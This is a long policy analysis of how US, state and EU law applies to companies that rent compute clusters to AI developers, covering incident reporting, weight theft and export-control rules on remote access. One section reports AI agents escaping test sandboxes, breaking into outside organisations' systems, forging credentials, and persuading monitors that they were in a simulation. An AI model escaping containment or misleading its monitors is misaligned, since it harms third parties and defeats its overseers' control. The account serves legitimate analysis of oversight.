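Both states have heavier rules for large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of any company that controls them or that they control. Google's 14 per cent stake in Anthropic is too small to give it control on its own. Both laws require any developer above the compute threshold to report critical incidents, whatever its revenue, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026)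 is therefore not quite right to describe neither law as applying to small developers. If Reflection AI trained a big enough model on SpaceX's machines while its revenue was still small, it would have to report an accident but would face no fine under these laws for failing to report it.

Renting can also change which state's law applies. The RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Claude already has customers there, so the Act applies to it wherever the machines are. But a model trained at Lake Mariner, near Buffalo, and never released would be covered because the cluster was in New York. Large developers will also have to file a statement with the state, naming their main owners and giving contact details. The Act doesn't require them to list their hosts, though the department could ask for that.

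### How the laws count compute

All three laws count the compute that went into a model, not the compute each host supplied, so splitting a run across four hosts doesn't take it below the threshold.

California and New York count the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes computing used to generate training data. A developer that used a model to write training data, as the Olmo 3 project did, would have to count that work in Europe but could argue for leaving it out in California. Because both states count reinforcement learning, they presumably also count the computing a model uses to generate answers during it.

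The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also very low for a modern cluster. At 40 per cent of peak speed, Colossus 1 would pass it in about 32 hours. A provider has to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. In practice, this means giving notice while planning the run, because a 13-day run on Colossus 1 would reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, before two weeks had passed since the crossing.

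California doesn't require a developer to announce a training run. The developer publishes a report when it releases the model. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The state might not learn about a model in training until it appeared in one of those summaries.

By 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that the law covers a model. Hosts' billing records would be the obvious evidence. For now, the only cluster the law deals with directly is CalCompute, a public one that California may build for researchers.

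### Two attempts to regulate the cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast links between its machines and a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed, so Colossus 1, with more than twice as many GPUs, would have been well above the threshold. The duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster, which clearly included the host and might have included a tenant with exclusive use.

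The order also asked the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies. Heim and colleagues say these would require the companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report whenever one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the checks to American customers, because under the order's terms a host like SpaceX wouldn't have had to check a tenant like Anthropic. The department proposed rules in 2024 but hadn't finished them when Trump revoked the order.

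SB 1047, which used the same 10^20 figure for clusters, would have gone further and covered American and foreign customers alike. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it paid and whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would have had to keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

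The bill would also have required the operator to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models, but it gave no rule for when to do so. That omission would have been serious for a host that competes with its tenant.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because he objected to regulating models by their size and cost, not because of the duties it placed on cluster operators. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped those duties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

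### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord covers companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of all these safeguards.

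SpaceX, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Two of the six rent large clusters to Anthropic, but the accord contains no duties for them as hosts. SpaceX's auditor will check its controls on Grok, and Anthropic's auditor will check the controls on Claude. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave did not sign.

If Anthropic trains on rented machines at Colossus, a thorough auditor would want to know who can reach them and whether they are connected to the internet. The accord gives that auditor no right to question SpaceX's staff, so Anthropic would have to obtain that right in the lease. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that the accord sets no single testing method.

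According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Missing those dates would not break any law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

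Congress is considering a firmer measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

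The bill measures training in dollars instead of FLOP. It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, so a developer that owns its chips counts the cost as if it had rented them. At $2.65 an hour for an H100, $100 million pays for about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 2025 price of $1.95, the same amount would have paid for about 7.4 × 10^25. A rise in rental prices would therefore bring smaller training runs under the law.

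Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company operating the AI would carry out the order itself, for example by blocking users or reducing the system's computing power. A tenant can do this on rented machines with its own software. But if the tenant refused, or had lost control of that software, the department could not order the host to cut the power, even though the host would be able to. Federal officials could also inspect sites, but they would need the host to let them into a rented one.

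The bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering the system to others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own clouds, so one of them might qualify as a seller if it sold enough. SpaceX would not qualify, because it only rents out the machines.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules for overseeing frontier AI. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to keep stronger state laws, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill mentions duties for developers but none for hosts.

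### An AI agent gets out of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached outside computers during tests of their hacking ability. Neither company has attributed any of these incidents to a host.

OpenAI's technical report describes how agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped on 8 July from a test environment that should have had no open internet access. They used flaws in software that OpenAI ran for its research machines. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

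Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. A monitoring tool had detected odd behaviour in the same series of tests on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented in its first account, published on 21 July.

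Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The first incident dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations straight away, and neither had noticed anything. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which it had missed in its first search.

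Renting played some part in OpenAI's case but did not cause the incident. Part of OpenAI's research environment ran on public cloud services, and the agents gained control of some of its accounts there. They also broke into one customer's application on Modal, a company that rents out compute, and used it to reach other systems. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. In its account of the incident, OpenAI doesn't name the owner of the machines that ran the tests.

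Anthropic's four incidents all happened in test environments built by the security firm Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic describes the infrastructure as dedicated and separate from its sensitive systems, but doesn't name the machines' owner either. The January and April incidents can't have happened at Colossus, because Anthropic didn't sign its first lease with SpaceX until 3 May.

A host might have noticed the problem by measuring traffic leaving its site, since test machines that are meant to be offline should send none. Anthropic accepts that closer review of its own or its partner's network logs might have revealed it. Unlike software that reads a model's written reasoning, a traffic log isn't affected by the model's arguments. When Anthropic tried one set of new monitors on the incident records, they missed the worst case because the model had argued persuasively that it was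 in a simulation. To use traffic logs this way, a host has to know which machines should be offline, so a tenant could give it a list and ask for a call if any of them connected to the outside.

Neither California's nor New York's law clearly required a report. California's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents forged credentials, which could count as deception, but the company could reply that its test was designed to make models break into systems. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. California allows 15 days to report a qualifying incident, and New York State Senate's *Section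 1422* (2026) will allow 72 hours. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk.

The host doesn't have to report in either state, but it may, because both states let any member of the public submit a report. Officials have to review only the reports from developers. The Kill Switch bill might not have covered these incidents, because it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Lieu and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

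OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission asked them for more information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales.

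The AI Act is hard to apply here because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the exemption ends once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. That is a sensible reading of the Act's purpose, but the companies can reasonably reply that a model that escapes from a test still hasn't gone on sale. The Commission's case is stronger against OpenAI, because one of its two models was already a product. The Commission may also have trouble imposing fines for events in July or earlier, because its power to fine these providers began on 2 August.

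Neither company has published a settlement with the organisations it harmed. Only the attorney general can collect California's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and victims cannot sue under New York's Act. Hugging Face would have to sue under ordinary law, probably claiming that OpenAI ran the tests negligently, and would have little reason to sue a host whose machines had worked as intended.

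If the host had caused the escape by connecting the wrong cable, the victim could sue both host and tenant, and the tenant could try to recover its losses under the lease. New York's Act expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. Standard cloud contracts, by contrast, make the customer responsible for what happens under its account. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude for its engineers, but it doesn't settle how Anthropic and Irregular would divide the costs.

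### A host's employee copies the weights

Suppose a technician at the host copies a finished model from a tenant's machines and sells it. The host is the most likely to notice, since it has the door records and the administrators' logs. The tenant may see unusual access to its storage, but it probably wouldn't detect someone removing a drive or reading a chip's memory. Quite possibly, nobody would notice until the model turned up somewhere else.

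Stealing a model's weights is not in itself a critical safety incident in California or New York. Both states' laws count unauthorised copying of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so until then the developer doesn't have to report the theft to either state. California's whistleblower rules also cover stolen weights that lead to property damage, but they protect only certain employees who work on safety risks. A SpaceX technician who reported the theft of Claude's weights would have to rely on another law for protection.

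Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", and California can fine them for not following their own description. The dispute over whether a host's staff count as insiders therefore has some legal weight. If Anthropic's published policy excludes them, Anthropic may have complied with it even if one of them steals the model from a data center Anthropic chose.

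The European rules are stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for these models, which calls for them to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Hosts have a separate duty under the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that requires cloud and data-centre companies operating in the EU to warn national authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. SpaceX's clusters in Memphis would normally fall outside that rule.

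American securities law may be the most useful here, because it covers both companies. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company has to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rules cover systems that a company uses as well as those it owns. If a leading Anthropic model were stolen, SpaceX would have to decide whether the theft was material to its own business. Anthropic would have the same duty once its shares were trading, and for Anthropic the loss would almost certainly be material. But investors would learn of the theft only after a company had noticed it and decided that it was material.

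The thief would face prosecution, and the tenant could sue both the thief and any company that knowingly used the model. Neither prosecution nor a lawsuit would help much if the buyer is a foreign government. A claim against the host would be difficult, because courts usually hold employers responsible for what staff do as part of their jobs, and stealing from a customer generally doesn't count. The tenant would have to show that the host broke a promise in the contract or was careless about security.

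The contract would then decide how much the tenant could recover. Amazon's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. If SpaceX's lease had a similar limit, it would be about $37 billion after a year at the full rate. Even then, the tenant couldn't recover most of its loss from a stolen model if the lease also excluded lost profits, as Amazon's terms do. Anthropic may have negotiated better terms.

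### A host sees signs of an undeclared run

A host would notice a long training run from its power and usage records, unless the tenant disguised it. But tenants in the United States currently have nowhere to declare such a run. If Anthropic used 200,000 of SpaceX's GPUs for one training job lasting two weeks, the run would most likely be legal. The lease, as SpaceX has described it, doesn't ban training.

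Under Executive Order 14110, Anthropic would have had to tell the government about the run, and SpaceX's records could have shown whether it complied. In Europe, the provider still has to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP that it intends to sell there, but the host doesn't have to check that the provider has done so.

SpaceX could volunteer the information, but it would take a legal risk. The lease probably requires it to keep Anthropic's affairs confidential. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law from 1986, also bars companies that offer computing to the public from volunteering most customer records to the government, though it is unclear whether a cluster leased to a single tenant counts as a service to the public. The act makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but a large training run by itself isn't one. A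 careful lawyer would tell SpaceX to wait for a subpoena.

California's channel for reports from the public accepts only reports of critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't cover a report that a developer is training a model. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a danger from their own employer's activities, so it wouldn't protect a SpaceX engineer who reported Anthropic.

If the run was legal, nobody owes anything. If the tenant had failed to notify the Commission, the tenant would pay the fine. The host is more likely to have to pay if it overreacts. For example, if SpaceX cut off a lawful run on a suspicion, Anthropic could claim for breach of contract. A 13-day run on 220,000 GPUs uses about $182 million of computing at $2.65 per chip-hour.

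Without the cluster rules, a host has several reasons under American law to keep its evidence of a large training run to itself. Requiring every host to report would reduce the legal risk of disclosure, because a company can't easily be sued for disclosing what the law requires.

### The site breaks its environmental permits

xAI, now part of SpaceX, started Colossus 1 in 2024 before the local grid could supply enough power, and brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial images that it said showed 35 turbines on the site. xAI had applied for permits for 15. The company's position was that temporary turbines could run for up to 364 days without one.

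In June 2025 the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI over the pollution. The site is close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Memphis that already had poor air. In July the Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 turbines, valid until January 2027, and opponents appealed.

The Memphis dispute happened long before Anthropic moved in, so it doesn't show a host breaking its permit while serving a tenant. A similar question came up nearer the time of the lease, over the power for Colossus 2. Some of that power comes from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and in February 2026 the NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue over turbines there that it said had no permits. The accusation doesn't prove a violation, but it shows how a tenant could move into a site that is already in a legal dispute.

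Neighbours and campaigners noticed the Memphis turbines from outside the fence, but a tenant that reaches its machines over a network might know only that the power was on. The US Clean Air Act puts duties on the owner or operator of a pollution source, so the operator of the turbines, not the tenant, has to keep emissions records and report to the local or state regulator. AI laws don't apply here because they concern what the model might do, not how it is powered.

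The host also pays the fines. At 2025 rates, a court could impose up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. If it treated each of 15 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.9 million a day. Under the June terms, Anthropic was paying SpaceX about $41 million a day. A host could rationally keep running the turbines and risk the fine, so an order to stop would matter much more than the fine.

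Such an order would hurt the tenant too. The permit allowed turbines with a combined output of about 247 megawatts, and Anthropic leases more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1. Anthropic's loss would depend on how much grid power the site has by then. The published terms don't show whether Anthropic would get a refund or could leave early.

A tenant can ask for copies of the permits before it signs, and for a price cut if a regulator shuts off the power. It could less easily claim to have no connection to the pollution. Anthropic doesn't run the turbines and probably has no legal liability for them, but its rent helps pay for the power, and people in Boxtown breathe the exhaust regardless of which company is using the machines.

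## What happens when the tenant is in another country?

American AI laws place no duties on a host, but American export controls now do if the host is abroad and its tenant is Chinese. The controls began as limits on shipping chips. A developer that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in a third country, and until November 2026 it was unclear whether US law prohibited that.

### How renting got around the chip controls

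The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery, so a Chinese developer couldn't have the chips sent to a subsidiary in Malaysia.

But a Malaysian company could buy the chips for its own data centre and rent them to the same developer without any chip entering China. The developer's engineers could log in from Beijing, send their code and data, train the model and download the weights. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry a model with a trillion weights in under three minutes.

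The bureau's advice seemed to allow this. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes an earlier statement that export rules didn't cover computing services, because the provider wasn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

Some Chinese companies used the opening early. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that the speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, so the import figures don't show how much capacity Chinese tenants were renting.

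### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The checks would have shown the government who was renting but would not have blocked the rentals. A Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips would not have had to check its customers at all.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau published in January 2025, would instead have limited chips by country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere except 18 allies and partners. Many other countries would have had a cap on how many chips they could have. A large cloud company could have got a single authorisation to build data centres abroad if it kept at least 75 per cent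 of its controlled chips in the US and certain allied countries. These limits would have left less capacity to rent in Southeast Asia, whoever the tenants were.

Companies were due to comply by 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the guidance that the bureau published instead. If a data centre trained AI models for a Chinese company, its chip supplier had to treat that as a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. The supplier then had to ask questions, but the red flag didn't prohibit the lease.

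Congress considered giving the bureau clearer power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill had not become law when the bureau acted on its own in November.

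The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had also caused confusion about ordinary sales. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. At the end of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that sales to such subsidiaries still needed a licence, as they had since 2023. The reminder dealt with who received the chips, so the legal position of a Chinese developer that only rented them remained unclear.

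### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent company is in one of these countries.

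The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. The threshold is 12 million TPP across all the chips that the restricted companies can use. National Law Review converted the threshold into numbers of chips.

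| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit for anyone training a large model. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 757 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule also counts inference, so a host doesn't have to work out from its power meters whether a tenant is training.

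WilmerHale reads the threshold as a total for all the restricted companies at a site, so two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would exceed it together. Data centres that share work and data over a network count as one site, so a host can't stay under the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips among its own linked buildings.

A Chinese developer also can't avoid the rule by hiring a contractor. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. If a Singapore company rents 5,000 GPUs to train a model for a client in Beijing, the host's supplier has to treat those GPUs as serving the client.

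The rule can also cover chips that a host already owns. Suppose a Malaysian host bought 5,000 H100s to serve local banks and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the host would need a licence even if the chips stay in the same racks, because the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer.

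### What a host has to find out

The host must identify its customers and check whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or through other companies. It must then give its chip supplier enough information about these checks for the supplier to satisfy the bureau. If the host can't or won't, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. The supplier must also warn the host that later renting more than the threshold to restricted companies will require a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes.

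This gives the US some influence over hosts it would find hard to inspect. A host that conceals its tenants may be unable to buy its next generation of chips. The threat is weaker if the host already has all the chips it wants, although the bureau can also penalise foreign companies directly.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see on shopping sites and social media. The supplier has to report the arrangement to the bureau, and the tenant may use the chips only for that purpose. A host would struggle to check how the tenant uses the chips. Companies train recommender systems too, so even a reliable training detector couldn't show whether a tenant was improving its shopping suggestions or building a chatbot.

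The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. As National Law Review interprets it, the rule wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from renting 10,000 GPUs in Texas, though separate controls on weapons and military-intelligence work could still apply. The rule does cover American companies' data centres abroad.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports listing the chips and who received them.

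Hosts that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and says that the bureau will decide case by case. The rule will work as a ban if officials refuse most applications, but it will mainly produce information about who rents what if they approve most of them.

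### Doubts about the law

The bureau maintains that some of these leases were illegal all along. It reads the 2023 rule as having required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has asked companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past leases "contestable". Those claims are hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice that computing services weren't exports.

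Earlier in November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia seems to have had the one-half limit in mind. A host with 100,000 H100s could have followed that instruction and still rented 49,000 of them to Chinese developers, about 65 times the new threshold.

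WilmerHale also questions whether the bureau has legal authority to issue the whole rule. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. There may have been disagreement inside the government too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

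A court challenge would probably focus on hosts that already have their chips. WilmerHale points out that the rule requires them to get a licence without identifying the prohibition that the licence would lift. The government has a stronger legal case on new shipments, because export controls have always governed who may receive American chips.

### What Chinese developers could lose

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, rents computing power to train them and prefers hosts outside China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas capacity. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace K4 would arrive in January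 2027, but a person with knowledge of the company estimated that it could slip to mid-2027. The person also said capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall.

This is one unnamed source's forecast of the worst case. Moonshot may keep some of its capacity if its hosts get licences. Its development has also slowed because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

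Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has the same two problems. It missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the blocks on distillation, and the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two problems affect different stages of development. Distillation helps mostly with the later training that goes into smaller updates, while a flagship model needs a large pre-training run and therefore a large cluster. By that reasoning, the rule should delay Kimi K4 more than improvements to K3.

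The Information reported in November that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia. The timing suggests the rule was the reason. 334 B200s would cost about $12 million a year at $4.08 an hour each, a price from the spring, so a $150 million lease of ordinary length would be far above the threshold.

Moonshot has also stepped up its search for capacity in Europe. European hosts can buy chips more easily than hosts in the five named countries, but they would need the same licence to rent Moonshot a large cluster.

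Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, which use both Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. China still struggles to make enough chips for training, and Triolo expects to learn in 2027 whether the Chinese systems can sustain a long training run at close to Western performance.

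### Auditing the compute each customer gets

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a way to check how much computing a host supplies to each customer. The paper predates the November rule and was written for a different limit. For example, the bureau might let a foreign host buy American chips only if it kept each customer's total below a certain number of FLOP.

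The host would first collect its billing records, its records of which chips it assigned to each customer, and any readings of the chips' utilisation or power use. It would then calculate each job's FLOP in the usual way, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time.

If the host can't measure utilisation, it can assume a standard rate for the chip-hours it billed or estimate the amount of computing from power use. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks that they match the total chip-hours billed. It sends the results to the bureau or a bureau-approved auditor twice a year.

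The November rule limits how much computing power restricted companies have at one time, not how much computing they do in total. Suppose one Chinese tenant rents 700 H100s for 180 days and another, at a different host, rents 4,200 for 30 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, both perform about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but only the second lease is above the threshold. An auditor enforcing the rule would therefore need the largest number of chips in use at any moment as well as the total computing done, and the same records contain both.

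The audit is much less effective if a customer spreads its work over several hosts. A developer that rented 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected hosts would stay below the threshold at every one. If it could train across all ten without losing speed, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over a year, and each host would report only a tenth of that. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that hosts share information through a common platform, as banks do to detect fraud.

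Reporting twice a year would also be slow. A large cluster can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a month, so the developer could have the finished model months before the bureau saw the figures. The host also prepares the figures itself, and if it were hiding a tenant, it would presumably leave that tenant out. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

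The bureau has a small budget, and the system of approved auditors doesn't exist yet. But many hosts will have to apply for licences by February if they want to keep their Chinese tenants. The bureau could make regular audits a condition of these licences, so that it would receive the records without sending inspectors to every site.

### Is it better to rent or to sell?

The argument for renting chips rather than exporting them is that the US keeps some control, because a host can cut off a tenant but a seller can't take back an exported chip. The host also has records of what the tenant used, whereas a buyer in China has no reason to give its records to the American government.

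Chips can also go missing after they are sold. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included filling a site with dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, so that inspectors wouldn't notice the real ones were gone.

Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This could expose a smuggled chip, but it can't show who is using one, so it wouldn't detect a developer in Beijing renting a chip in Malaysia.

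Opponents of renting reply that the controls are meant to limit how much computing Chinese developers can do, and a rented H100 does the same calculations as a bought one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. Cutting off a tenant that has already finished training also comes too late, because the tenant can keep using the weights on other machines.

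A longer-term argument for allowing some rental is that restrictions could push the Chinese industry towards its own chips, making it less vulnerable to foreign controls. A developer that has rebuilt its software for Huawei's hardware is less exposed to new American rules. Chan thinks the restrictions could have this effect, although he expects them to widen the gap between Chinese and American models in the near term.

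The effect of a lease on export controls depends largely on which chips the tenant could otherwise buy. Since January 2026 the US has been willing to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, which include a cap linked to the volume of American sales and a list of intended remote users in certain countries. If the US is willing to license the sale of 5,000 H200s to a Chinese company, it would keep more control by letting the company rent them from a host that keeps good records. The policy doesn't cover Blackwell chips, so a Chinese developer that rents those gets computing power it couldn't legally have bought. That lease weakens export controls even if the host keeps perfect records.

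The host's location also matters. A US court can order a host in Texas to produce its records, and the US government has many ways to put pressure on it. With a Malaysian host, Washington's main threat is to withhold future chips. If Chinese developers are going to rent American chips at all, it is better that they rent them in Texas than in Malaysia. But the November rule lets the Texas host rent to them without a licence, and doesn't require it to find out who its tenants are or to report them.

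## Does renting make AI development faster, more concentrated or harder to pause?

The argument that renting speeds up AI development assumes that the host wasn't using all its chips and that the tenant will use them to develop better models. Suppose a host leases out a cluster of 100,000 chips, some of which it had been using to develop its own models. The tenant keeps 90,000 of them busy, using 60,000 for development and 30,000 to serve customers. The two-thirds share for development matches Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, although that estimate also includes the company's everyday use of Claude.

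| Chips the host used for development before the lease | Chips the tenant uses for development | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60,000 | +40,000 |
| 50,000 | 60,000 | +10,000 |
| 90,000 | 60,000 | −30,000 |

In this example, the lease increases the total work on new models only if the host was using fewer than 60,000 chips for its own new models. SpaceX's AI company reportedly used less than half its capacity in 2025, so leasing out Colossus 1 probably increased the total. The effect is less clear at Colossus 2, where SpaceX has trained Grok, because SpaceX might otherwise have used the chips it leases to Anthropic there for its own research.

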